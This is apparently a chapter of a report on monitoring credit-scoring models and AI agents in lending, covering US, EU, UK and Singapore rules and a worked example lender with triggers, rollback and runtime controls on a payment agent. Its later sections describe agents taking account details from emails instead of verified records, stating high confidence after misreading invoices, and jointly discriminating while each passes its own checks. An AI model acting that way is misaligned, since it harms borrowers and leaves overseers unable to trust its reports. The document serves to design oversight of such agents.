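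The agencies describe two checks on a model in use. In ongoing monitoring, a bank checks whether the model still performs as expected when the bank's products, clients, data or markets change. Our lender does this when it tracks the spread of applicants across its risk bands. In outcomes analysis, a bank compares the model's estimates with what happened, as our lender does when it counts a cohort's defaults after a year. The 2011 letter called for a review of every model at least once a year. The new one lets the bank set the frequency based on the kind of model, its importance and when new data arrive.

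The agencies also let the bank decide how to respond to a bad result. If a model's errors keep exceeding the bank's own performance thresholds, they say adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding it "may be warranted". Suppose our lender sets a limit of 83 defaults per cohort and counts 90. Rebuilding the model, adding a safety margin to its predictions, or recording why the lender chose to do nothing could each be consistent with the guidance. Staff have to act on the breach only if the lender's own policy requires it.

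A bank that buys a model from a supplier may never see the code or the data behind it. The agencies still consider it sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design and continually check its results. Many of the British firms in the 2026 survey would struggle to meet this standard, because most relied mainly on their suppliers' assurances.

The most demanding idea in the guidance is "effective challenge", which means that objective experts analyse a model critically and get it changed where necessary. They need relevant expertise, enough independence, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about a change. Standing is probably the hardest to secure. Upstart's outside monitor was expert and independent, but it could only make recommendations. An analyst at our lender who reports to the head of credit risk may have access to someone who can get the model changed, but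 too little independence to tell them something unwelcome.

The definition of model risk has also narrowed. The 2011 letter defined it as the potential for adverse consequences from wrong or misused model outputs, but the agencies now refer to adverse financial consequences. They don't say whose finances count, but their examples are a bank's losses, errors in its accounts and its flawed financial decisions. When our lender rejects an applicant who would have repaid, it loses 600 in profit, and the applicant may lose more. A bank could follow the guidance closely without measuring the applicant's loss.

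Most small lenders fall outside the guidance. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. If our lender's average loan were $10,000, it would lend $240 million a year, less than 1% of $30 billion. They say the guidance may also suit a smaller bank with significant exposure to model risk, which could describe a lender whose model makes most of its decisions. But that lender would have to be a bank, because the agencies do not supervise most other consumer lenders.

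The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI on the grounds that both are new and changing quickly. If our lender used an agent to collect payslips, question applicants and release the money, SR 26-2 would cover the credit score but not the agent. The agencies say only that a bank's existing risk management should guide its controls for such tools. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises this gap and asks whether a bank could name the individual, rather than the committee, accountable for each agent in its critical processes. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, says the agencies will issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. Such a request gathers comments and imposes no duties. The bulletin also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring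 models, which dealt specifically with lending.

The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", but in a footnote they keep the right to act on violations of law and on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An OCC rule also lets examiners cite such guidance as an example of safe conduct, although they may not treat a departure from it as a violation.

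For our lender, the difference would mainly affect when an examiner could object. If the lender never compared predictions with defaults, the examiner could not criticise it simply for departing from the guidance, but could object to the lending itself if the default rate then rose to 10%. At that rate each month's loans would lose money, and the lender would have made such loans for a year before the first affected cohort matured.

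### The OCC's guide for examiners

The OCC, which supervises national banks, filled part of the gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence*, a framework that helps its examiners assess how banks use AI. It covers uses including lending, payments, fraud detection and customer service. The OCC says the framework applies more to generative and agentic AI, because the April guidance already covers other models.

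The OCC's main principle here is that the strength of a bank's controls could depend on the consequences of a failure rather than on how advanced the technology is. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be a greater risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. This agrees with the decision theory of referrals, in which the case for a review depends on how much is at stake and how much of it the firm could recover. Without this principle, a bank's risk department could easily make the mistake of spending months on an impressive language model and barely checking a short script that moves money.

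According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC distinguishes human-in-the-loop approval from human-on-the-loop supervision. A human-on-the-loop supervisor must have the authority and the practical ability to intervene. Knight's staff had no guidance on when to disconnect the router, so they would not have met this requirement.

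The OCC suggests that banks base their performance measures, thresholds and escalation on the consequences of an error, the system's autonomy and how quickly the system changes. It also suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Our lender needs both, because its average default rate could stay at 3% all year even if a fault in the credit-bureau feed led it to decline 40 good applicants in an afternoon.

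Before deploying a system, a bank may write down what would require human review or suspension. For its more consequential or autonomous systems, it may also test how it would contain a failure, suspend the system, keep serving customers and remedy any harm. These suggestions are sensible and address what went wrong at Knight better than anything in the April guidance. But Morrison Foerster's summary describes nearly all of them as things a bank "may" or "could" do.

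The framework is not binding, and banks are not expected to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). It will probably influence them anyway. *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026) reported that banks typically comply closely with such documents. Banks will also want to prepare for the questions they know examiners may ask. A source told The Daily Record (2026) that AI was already coming up in every bank examination by June, although regulators were still trying to understand how banks used it rather than prescribing what they should do.

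Neither federal document requires a bank to report a faulty model to anyone. A separate rule from 2021 gives banks 36 hours to notify their regulator of serious computer-security incidents. Errors in a model's assessments of applicants, with no obvious malfunction, would not usually qualify as such an incident.

### State examiners and letters to declined applicants

State agencies are the main supervisors of many American lenders. On 16 September 2026 the Conference of State Bank Supervisors published its own AI framework for examiners, which covers state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank lenders, according to its press release on Targeted News Service. This makes the framework more relevant than SR 26-2 to a lender like ours. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks and that the framework gives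 their examiners questions to ask, documents to request and risk tiers. The framework also covers generative AI, which the federal model-risk guidance leaves out (PYMNTS, *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists*, 2026).

Insurance regulators in twelve states have been testing a set of questions about AI for insurers since March 2026, according to minutes from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC, 2026). Some states used the questions in examinations they had already planned, and others sent them as a separate questionnaire.

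Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a much older federal law, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it declines the application, it must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. These duties apply to banks and other lenders, whatever kind of model they use. In 2023 the CFPB told lenders that using a complex algorithm does not excuse them. The duties come from the statute, so they do not depend on that advice.

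Denial letters can also help a lender monitor its model. Our lender declines about 700 people a week. If 70 of their letters usually cite a lack of credit history and one week 200 do, the credit bureau feed has probably failed, and the lender can find out before any loans mature. This works only if the letters give the real reasons for denial, and Earnest's allegedly sometimes did not.

The letters help applicants as a group much less. Each person learns why the lender declined them but not how it treated anyone else, and the lender doesn't have to send the letters to a regulator. An applicant who receives an accurate reason may still not know that the model gives that factor too much weight.

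### The EU's duties for credit scoring

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness or prices their life and health insurance as high-risk, but it exempts systems that detect financial fraud. The Act divides duties between a system's provider and its deployer. Our lender would be a deployer if it bought its model, and both provider and deployer if it built the model for its own use.

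Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice anomalies, disregard or reverse its outputs, and stop it safely. Providers must also help those people stay aware of automation bias. The article does not require a person to approve each loan, or proof that the oversight works. The lack of required proof is a weakness, because the radiologists in the mammogram experiment were free to reject the AI's wrong suggestions and often failed to.

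Article 26 has the most direct effect on a lender. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think the system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. If it identifies a serious incident, it must tell the provider immediately, and then the authorities.

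Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on its system's performance, including data from deployers, throughout the system's life. This could help with a fault that no single lender can see, because the provider may be able to combine results from all the lenders that use its model.

The provider must base this work on a written monitoring plan. The original Act required the European Commission to issue a compulsory template for the plan. In November 2025, the Commission proposed replacing the template with guidance while keeping the duty to have a plan. Stating in the plan which results would make the provider change the model matters more than filling in a standard form.

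Article 73 requires a provider to report a serious incident to the authorities immediately after finding a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the incident and its system. The report is due at most 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the deployer, became aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a breach that is widespread across EU countries. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination in lending can count.

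Suppose our lender operates in the EU and finds that, since the supplier's latest update, the model declines women far more often than men with the same finances. The lender must suspend the model and tell the supplier and the authorities. If the lender kept using the model while the supplier took its full 15 days to report, the model would score about 2,500 more applications. The duty to suspend therefore protects applicants much more than the duty to report.

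If the default rate rose from 3% to 4%, the lender would probably have nothing to report under the Act, because the rise would cost it money without threatening anyone's health, safety or rights. The Act's reporting duties cover harm to people, while the American guidance is mostly about harm to banks, so a lender that followed only one of them could miss problems that the other covers.

The deadlines run from when someone becomes aware of the incident, so for a lender that never compares approval rates for men and women, they may never begin. The monitoring duty should prevent this, but the Act treats a bank as having met that duty if it follows the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. Those rules don't prescribe a test for lending decisions either. Article 26 therefore requires less AI-specific work from banks than it first appears to.

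For lenders, the national financial supervisor will normally enforce the Act and can order a firm to correct or withdraw a system. Breaches of these duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Applicants will not benefit from these rules for some time. EU lawmakers agreed on 7 May 2026 to move the duties for this group of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to RiskTemplate's *AI Risk & Governance*. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 made the delay law for most of them. The original Act also exempted systems already in use when the duties began, until someone significantly changed their design. A lender might therefore have a reason not to redesign an old scorecard, even if it has drifted.

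European applicants have some rights in the meantime. EU data-protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing and, where it permits them, usually lets the person ask for human intervention and contest the result. The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, lets applicants request an explanation and a human review when a lender assesses them automatically. These rights allow case escalation, which can correct one decision at a time, much as the tribunals did with Robodebt debts, and only for people who ask.

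### Britain and Singapore

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Prudential Regulation Authority's 2023 principles on model risk cover validation, monitoring and limits on a model's use. The regulator also asks each bank to make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework. The principles apply to banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models, so they would not cover a small consumer lender.

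The FCA's Consumer Duty has a wider reach. Firms that serve retail customers must monitor the outcomes those customers get and act when the outcomes are poor, and their boards must review the results at least once a year. The duty is binding and doesn't mention any particular technology, so it still applies if a lender replaces a model with an agent or a spreadsheet. British firms must also tell the FCA immediately about matters that could cause customers serious harm. The British rules otherwise let firms decide which outcomes to measure and what counts as poor.

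The Bank of England and the European Central Bank have more recently concentrated on pressing banks to improve their recovery plans because AI could disrupt markets sooner than they had feared, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). A good recovery plan would help our lender keep working after it suspended its model, but would not specify when to suspend it.

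The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in 2018. In November 2025 it proposed broader guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions, which also cover generative AI and agents. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI, judge how much each use matters, and scale their monitoring and human oversight accordingly. MAS guidelines are not law, but MAS can consider how well a firm follows them when it assesses the firm's overall risk. This gives them more weight than SR 26-2, which is also formally guidance.

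Singapore also sets a strict deadline, but for technology failures. A bank must notify MAS within one hour of discovering one that severely affects its operations or materially affects its service to customers, and must explain the cause within 14 days. This clearly covers a collapsed payment system, but probably not a scoring model that answers every application promptly and gets some of them wrong.

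| Regime | Who should watch | Who must hear of a problem, and how fast | Who can order a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 | The bank, in ways it chooses | Nobody outside the bank | The bank. Regulators can act against unlawful or unsafe practices. |
| OCC framework | The bank, with examiners asking how | It adds no reporting duty | As above. The bank may set conditions for suspension in advance. |
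| US state supervision | The lender, with state examiners asking how | The examiner, during an examination | State regulators, under their own laws |
| US credit-denial law | The lender, which must know its reasons | The applicant, normally within 30 days | Courts and regulators, if the lender breaks the law |
| EU AI Act, mostly from December 2027 | Provider and deployer | Authorities: without undue delay for risks to people, and within 15 days for most serious incidents | The deployer must suspend a system that may endanger people. Authorities can order its withdrawal. |
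| UK | The firm | The FCA, immediately for serious matters | The firm. Regulators can restrict its business. |
| Singapore | The firm | MAS, within one hour for severe technology failures | The firm. MAS can issue directions. |

None of these regimes sets a number at which a lender must stop using a credit model.

### Should the duties be binding?

The case for flexible guidance is partly statistical. A law could require every lender to investigate when its population stability index passes 0.25, the old rule of thumb. In very small samples, the index would often pass that threshold by chance. The same rule would not have required our lender to investigate when its approvals fell by 350 a month, because its index was only 0.03. A sensible threshold depends on the number of applications, the consequences of an error and how long outcomes take to arrive, and legislators don't know these for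 each firm.

Technology also changes faster than law. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, notes that regulators therefore consider definitive guidance on generative and agentic AI impractical, but argues that banks must still confront the risks. The EU's delay gives the regulators' view some support, since lawmakers had to postpone their deadline within two years of passing the Act. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants lighter oversight of low-risk uses (Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*). This matters a lot for small lenders, because a full monitoring programme could cost them more than the faults it would catch.

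Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners don't need new rules because they already have tools for making sure these systems operate safely. An examiner who reads a lender's files can adapt to its circumstances, unlike a statute. But this argument depends on examiners being free to press a bank before it loses money, and American regulators have been limiting that freedom. The OCC and the FDIC have raised the threshold for warnings and enforcement, to focus on material financial risks instead of process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. The OCC may also tolerate practices at a community bank that would lead to enforcement at a large one (Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*).

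The new limits on bank examiners have a reasonable motive. Examiners who collect missing documents can keep a bank busy without making it safer, and Citigroup had plenty of paperwork. Yet an unwritten threshold and an alarm that nobody is responsible for also look like failures of process and documentation until they cause a loss. The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has called on regulators to scrap the limits because they could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks (Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). A group of attorneys general wants Congress to take the opposite approach from the agencies that excluded agentic AI from their guidance (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

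The better argument for binding duties is that guidance relying on a firm's own interests will work better for wrong approvals than for wrong declines. A lender has every reason to notice a rise in defaults, because it pays for them. It has much less reason to look for creditworthy people it turned away, because each one costs it 600 and it would have to spend money to learn that they exist. Upstart, for example, was unusually open with its monitor but still refused the rule that would most often have required it to adopt a fairer model.

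Binding duties may not work either if they are vague. British lenders already have to monitor customers' outcomes under the Consumer Duty, yet only about half of the financial firms in the 2026 survey reported ongoing monitoring of their AI. Some of the others may monitor outcomes without thinking of it as monitoring AI. Even so, the figure is a reason to doubt that Article 26 will change much by itself, since it requires deployers to monitor without specifying what they must find out.

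Lawmakers could avoid most of the statistical objection by making the procedure binding and letting each firm choose its own thresholds. A lender would have to set those thresholds in advance, name a person who can suspend the model, record what that person did each time a result crossed a threshold, and report serious harm to customers by a deadline. These duties would cost a small lender little and would work for both scorecards and AI agents.

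A lender could respond by setting thresholds so loose that nothing ever crosses them. An examiner could expose this by calculating how much the lender would lose before it had to act. If our lender promised to act only when defaults reached 6%, its monthly net gain would first fall from 804,000 to 408,000, and the examiner could ask the board why it would accept that loss. Loose thresholds for declined applicants would be harder to challenge, because the damage doesn't show in the lender's accounts. In that case, a regulator might have to require a particular test, such as comparing approval rates between groups or lending to a small random sample of people the model would decline.

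Nobody can yet settle the dispute with evidence, because the EU's duties have not taken effect and the American guidance is less than a year old. After December 2027, researchers could compare how long similar lenders in the EU and the US take to correct a fault after it first appears in their data. They would need access to the lenders' internal records, which neither system currently gives them.

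## Building a monitoring programme: a lender's example from first log to shutdown

No regulator sets a threshold at which our lender must stop using its model, so the lender has to set its own. It also has to decide who reads each measurement, what that person may do about a bad result, and how to put things right for customers. Its monitoring budget of two analysts and 25,000 a month should be enough, provided it keeps the list of measures short.

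### Inventory, ranking and baseline

The lender starts by listing every system that makes or influences a decision. The Federal Reserve's guidance describes such an inventory as common practice for models, but the lender should also list simple rules like the one behind Robodebt. Its inventory has five entries: the scoring model, the automatic decline rules, the credit-bureau feed, a fraud filter, and a language model that drafts replies to customers.

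Each entry records the system's owner, current version, data sources and permitted uses. The OCC also suggests recording what a system is not designed to do, according to Morrison Foerster. Suppose the marketing team uses the credit score to decide who sees an advertisement. The score may be accurate, but nobody has checked how this use would change the mix of people who apply.

The lender then ranks the entries by how much a failure would harm its customers and itself. The scoring model comes first because it decides 4,000 applications a month without review. The bureau feed makes no decisions, but it comes second because a fault in it would disrupt both the scoring model and the fraud filter. The language model needs only an occasional check because staff read every reply it drafts before sending it. Similarly, the Federal Reserve's guidance allows a bank to do little more with an unimportant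 model than keep it on the list and watch for signs that it has become important.

Next, the lender needs a baseline, a record of what is normal. Most of the figures, such as 20% of applicants in each risk band and 60 defaults per cohort, come from validation, the testing usually done before first use. But override rates cannot be measured until officers are using the model, so the lender sets provisional limits for those and revises them after three months. *AI Application Operations*, which grew out of workshops with Swedish companies and public agencies, also treats early thresholds as provisional because only real use can show whether a system is worth having.

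The lender should then freeze the baseline. If it compared each cohort only with the one before, the default rate could climb from 3% to 4% over ten cohorts, each with two more defaults than the last, and no single increase would look unusual.

### What to log

Every later step depends on a record that the lender makes at the time of each decision. For each application, it logs:

- A reference number that all its systems share, the date, and the sales channel, including the name of any broker.
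- The inputs exactly as the model received them, with blanks left blank.
- The versions of the model and the decline rules, and the cut-off in force.
- The score, the automatic decision, and the reasons in any decline letter.
- The name of any officer who reviewed the file, the officer's decision, and the reason for any override.
- Later events: the first payment, missed payments up to 12 months, and any complaint or appeal.

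The lender needs its own copy of the inputs because a credit bureau may later correct an applicant's file, and an analyst who looked it up again would then see information the model never had. The copies need little storage, since 5,000 applications a month add only 60,000 entries a year.

Staff can add a correction to the log, but nobody can overwrite an entry. The analysts work with reference numbers instead of names, and sales managers see only totals for their own channel. Internal auditors can read everything, but the system records each time anyone opens a named file. The lender should also decide in advance how it would give a regulator or outside auditor access, because designing confidentiality safeguards slowed Upstart's monitor considerably.

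### Measures and triggers

How often the lender checks a measure depends on how quickly new cases arrive. It can count missing bureau files every day, but an approval ratio for a small group would jump around from month to month, so the lender pools six months of applications. The owner must investigate after an amber trigger, while a red trigger requires them to act first and investigate afterwards. All the values in this table are illustrative.

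| Measure | Amber | Red | Owner | Deadline after red | Action after red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications with no bureau file, daily | 5% | 15% | Head of data | 1 hour | Stop automatic declines for those files |
| Overrides with the same reason, weekly | 10 | 40 | Head of underwriting | 1 working day | Send similar cases to officers and look for a common fault |
| Mix of applicants, monthly | One risk band's share moves by 5 points | Approvals 20% above or below 2,000 | Monitoring lead | 5 working days | Have officers review a sample of the new kind of applicant |
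| Missed first payments in a channel with 500 loans a month, monthly | 10 | 13 | Monitoring lead | 1 working day | Limit automatic approval in that channel to band 1 |
| Defaults in each matured cohort, monthly | CUSUM total of 30 | 83 in one cohort | Chief risk officer | 5 working days | Tighten the cut-off, or undo a recent update |
| Approval ratio between groups, six months pooled | Below 0.90 | Below 0.80 | Compliance officer | 10 working days | Suspend the rule or variable responsible and search for a fairer model |
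| Default rate among randomly approved band 3 applicants, yearly | Below 9.1% | Below 6.8% | Chief risk officer | 1 month | Start approving band 3 |
| Planted errors that officers catch, quarterly | Below 60% | Below 40% | Head of underwriting | 1 month | Reduce caseloads and add second reviews |

For the random sample from band 3, a low default rate is a warning sign, because it means the lender has been turning away people who would have repaid. A rate at or below the red limit of 6.8% is unlikely to be due to chance in a sample of 600, because the limit is well below the break-even rate. If the table left out this measure, the approval ratio and the count of overrides, it would mostly protect the lender's money.

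The lender can estimate beforehand how often false alarms will occur. If 1% of borrowers normally miss their first payment, a channel with 500 loans a month will reach ten missed payments by chance about once in 32 months, and 13 about once in 40 years. The lender has four channels of this size, so it should expect one or two false amber alerts a year from this measure and almost no false red alerts.

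Each owner has a named deputy, because Citigroup's alerts reached a covering desk on the day of the incident. If neither the owner nor the deputy acknowledges a red alert within half the deadline, the software calls the chief risk officer.

The analysts first check whether the number is real or comes from a broken feed. They then use the log to see whether the problem is confined to one channel, group or model version, and estimate how much harm another day of normal operation would do. If they haven't answered these questions by a red deadline, the owner takes the action in the table anyway.

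### Restricting, rolling back and stopping

The lender can intervene by restricting the model to fewer kinds of application, rolling back to the previous version, or stopping automatic decisions altogether. Rolling back helps if a recent update caused the problem, but not if borrowers have changed, in which case the older version may be even worse.

The choice depends on how fast harm builds up. If the lender stopped lending for a day and all of that day's applicants went to competitors, it would lose about 26,800 in net gain. A rise in the default rate from 3% to 4% costs it about 4,400 a day, so a restriction is usually a better response to slow drift than a full stop. A full stop makes more sense when the bureau feed breaks, because each hour of automatic declines harms more people, while a pause only delays their answers.

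Any analyst on duty can restrict or pause the model without asking permission. Only the chief risk officer can switch it back on, and they must record why. This makes the model easier to stop than to restart, a safeguard Knight Capital needed.

The lender also needs a fallback for when the model is off. It keeps a short scorecard that doesn't use the credit-bureau feed, because a fault in that feed could otherwise disable both. The scorecard is less accurate than the model, so the lender uses it only for the clearest 3,500 applications a month. Officers can review another 1,000, and the remaining 500 join a queue. If officers take the oldest files first, the wait for new applicants will reach 30 days, the time US law normally allows for a decision, after about two months. The lender has until then to repair the model, find more reviewers or accept fewer applications.

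An untested fallback may not work, so twice a year the lender switches the model off for a morning. The analysts measure the time from the alarm to the last automatic decision and check that decline letters still give true reasons. At least one drill should take place while the usual owner is on holiday. The first drill will probably reveal a problem, such as a password that only one person knows.

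### One alert, from detection to repair

On 6 May, the analysts count the missed first payments on loans made in March and find 30 among 2,000 loans, where 20 would be normal. The total alone could be chance, but 14 of the 30 are among the 500 loans that came through brokers, where five would be normal, and 14 is above the red limit. The other three channels have 16 between them, against an expected 15.

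The monitoring lead checks the figures and finds that two of the 14 borrowers had mistyped their account numbers and paid a few days late. The head of sales points out that the true count is 12, which is only amber. Under the lender's rules, the alert level is based on the original count, because otherwise someone would try to get every red alert downgraded.

That afternoon, the monitoring lead limits automatic approval of broker applications to band 1. Officers now have to review the brokers' band 2 applicants, about 250 a month. This takes up a quarter of their capacity, so the model will decline some band 3 applicants whom an officer would otherwise have reviewed.

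The chief risk officer, the chief executive and the chair of the board's risk committee receive a one-page notice the same day. It gives the count and the limit, the restriction, the number of loans that may be affected, what the lender doesn't yet know, and the date of the next decision. The lender must tell senior managers about the restriction but doesn't need their approval for it.

The investigation is quick because the log includes each broker's name. Seven of the remaining 12 borrowers used the same firm, which arranged 60 of the 500 loans and would normally have fewer than one missed payment among them. Many of its clients stated incomes just above the level at which the score improves. On 1 March, the lender had also stopped asking brokers' clients for payslips, to speed up approvals. The model had worked as designed but had been given false incomes. The lender drops the firm, brings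 back payslip checks for all brokers, and lifts the restriction on 20 May.

Remediation takes longer. The firm arranged about 130 loans between 1 March and 6 May. The lender asks those borrowers for payslips and finds that 45 earned less than their forms stated. It then reruns their applications through the March version of the model, correcting only the income. The model would have approved 15 of them and declined the other 30.

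Those 30 borrowers have loans they may not be able to afford, and some may not know that the broker changed their figures. The lender offers them lower payments over a longer term, refunds their late fees and corrects their credit records where its own lack of checks contributed to the problem. It refers anyone who appears to have lied to the fraud team. The lender also writes to about 125 band 3 applicants who missed a review because officers were busy with broker files, and offers them one.

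The lender would use much the same procedure after wrongly declining people. If the bureau feed had failed for a week, the lender would wait until it was working, rerun every application that had a blank file, and contact everyone whose result changed, including those who had never complained. The rerun has to go back to when the fault began, which may be well before anyone noticed it. Someone outside the team that caused the fault should check a sample of the corrected cases before the lender closes the matter.

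If the lender had waited for 12-month defaults, it would have found the broker problem about ten months later. At 14 such loans a month and an assumed default rate of 40%, early detection avoided about 55 defaults, which would have cost 330,000.

Finally, the lender reviews the trigger. It worked, but a weekly check for incomes bunching just above a cut-off could have caught the problem in March. Before adding that check, an analyst runs it on two years of logs to see how often it would have raised an alarm. The lender also drops any measure that has never led to a useful action. Temporary changes to a limit expire after 90 days unless the chief risk officer renews them. Citigroup's London business could have benefited from such a rule when it loosened its price limit.

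### Staffing and independence

The two analysts report to the chief risk officer, whose pay doesn't depend on the number of loans. The head of sales can comment on a trigger but can't change one. The business teams remain responsible for fixing their own systems, because if the monitoring team did the repairs, it would be checking its own work.

Our lender can't afford the separate validation department that a large bank might have. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, however, the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is rather than on how departments are organised. One analyst can set a threshold and the other can try to find fault with it. An outside reviewer can examine both analysts' work once a year. If the lender has internal auditors, they should check whether the programme operates as written rather than repeat the analysis.

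Two people also cannot watch a model at night and at weekends, so the software should pause automatic declines itself at those times if too many bureau files are missing. A false alarm would delay some answers until Monday, but that is less harmful than a weekend of wrong declines.

### If a vendor supplies the model

A lender is still responsible for the decisions of a model it buys. Singapore's regulator, MAS, finalised AI guidelines in October 2026 that hold financial institutions accountable for AI in their services even when a third party develops or operates it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). The guidelines take effect on 7 October 2027, and firms can adopt them in phases, as reported in Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026).

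Most of our lender's trigger table would stay the same, because the lender can still record what it sends to the vendor, what score comes back and who repays. But it may not know when the model changes. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Assurance* that cloud providers can update a language model without notice and alter its behaviour in every product that uses it. They work for the consultancy Thoughtworks and recommend continually rerunning a fixed set of tests. Our lender could resubmit the same 200 old applications every Monday. With a conventional scoring model, even one changed score would mean the model had changed. A language model's answers vary even without an update, so the lender would have to compare averages over repeated runs.

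The broker case would also have been harder to repair. The lender needed the March version of the model to find out which of the 45 loans that version would have declined, and could not have been certain if the vendor had deleted it. The contract should require a version number with every score, notice of updates, access to old versions for as long as the loans last, and a deadline for reporting faults. Aldridge and Krawciw also propose vendor attestations and contracts that govern how the vendor's system connects to the firm's own.

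A small lender may lack the bargaining power to get all this. It should at least keep its own fallback scorecard, so that it can keep lending if it stops using the vendor's model.

### An agent that makes payments

Suppose our lender now uses an AI agent to pay out loans, refund overpayments and pay brokers their commission. The harm from an inaccurate credit score usually takes months to appear, but money paid out wrongly can be gone in minutes. The lender therefore needs controls before each payment as well as monitoring afterwards.

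The lender first lists the actions the agent may take and blocks everything else. The agent may pay an approved loan once, into an account in the borrower's name, and may not change the account details itself. If the lender makes about 100 loans of 10,000 every working day, it could cap a single payment at 15,000 and the day's total at 1.2 million. It also needs a cap for each payee, because otherwise the agent could send 50,000 to one account in five payments of 10,000.

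In July 2026, MAS published a design for controls of this kind, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), which it had developed with eight companies including HSBC, JPMorganChase and Visa. PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* describes its four components. One confirms the agent's identity and authority, another stores the rules, a third checks each proposed action against them, and the last is a log of every decision. Each action has one of four outcomes, which our lender could use like this:

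- Execute automatically: the approved amount goes to an account that the lender has already verified.
- Execute and flag for review: a customer receives a third small refund in one month.
- Pause for a person's approval: the borrower changed bank accounts yesterday.
- Deny: the agent tries to pay someone who is neither a borrower nor a registered broker.

Companies have applied SAFR to agent-assisted payments and treasury operations, according to Lim's *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents* (2026). This is good evidence that firms can build such controls, but it doesn't show how many bad payments the controls prevent. SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, as Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) points out. MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance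 on agents would be useful, according to Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026).

The lender should reserve holds for steps that it can't undo. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) also recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, with regular audits of the human oversight. A hold needs a safe default in case nobody answers. Our lender, unlike a Brazilian bank holding an instant transfer, can cancel a payment that nobody reviews in time, though this delays the loan.

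The log for an agent has to record the whole sequence of actions, including the instruction, the documents the agent read, the tools it used, and the payment. As Badagi and colleagues note, an agent can reach a correct result by an incorrect method. It might, for example, pay the right borrower but take the account number from an email instead of the verified record. That payment would pass every check on its amount and recipient, but the next email might come from a thief. An analyst who read 20 complete sequences a week would probably notice a habit like this fairly soon.

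Aldridge and Krawciw propose a kill switch that responds to confidence signals inside the model rather than to the agent's stated confidence. This makes sense because an agent's stated confidence may be high even when it has misread an invoice. But a lender that rents its agent may not have access to those signals, so it still needs fixed spending limits.

### Can compliant agents discriminate together?

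Checking agents one at a time can miss problems that arise between them. Suppose one agent is allowed to update customers' bank details and another is allowed to pay whatever account is on file. Together they could send a loan to a thief, even though each stays within its permissions.

Discrimination can also build up across several agents. Suppose three agents screen each application in turn, and each passes 90% of applicants with short credit histories and 95% of everyone else. The ratio for each agent is 0.95, which is above the lender's amber limit of 0.90. After all three, 73% of the first group and 86% of the second remain, so the ratio is 0.85, which is below the limit. The lender would find this breach only by measuring the final result.

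The most detailed recent argument on this subject is *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026). Its central claim is that a group of agents can break a rule about overall outcomes even if every agent passes its own checks. The three researchers work at the AI lab of the Spanish bank Santander, but they write in their own name and do not claim that the bank uses their design.

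They prove this with a counterexample. Two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy, but one has thinner credit files, so the agents' estimates for that group are less certain. Leaving out random error, each agent calculates:

score = estimated creditworthiness − caution × uncertainty

Suppose caution is 0.3 and the agent approves scores of at least 0.5. An applicant with an estimate of 0.60 and uncertainty of 0.30 scores 0.51 and gets a loan. Another with the same estimate but uncertainty of 0.65 scores 0.405 and does not get one. The check on each agent tests only whether applicants with equal scores get equal decisions. Every agent passes, but the group with thin files gets fewer loans.

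This example proves less than the paper's title suggests. A single agent using the formula would already approve fewer people with thin credit files, and measuring its approval rates would reveal this, so the problem is mainly a weak check. The example of three agents in a row is stronger, because each agent would pass even a test of its approval rates.

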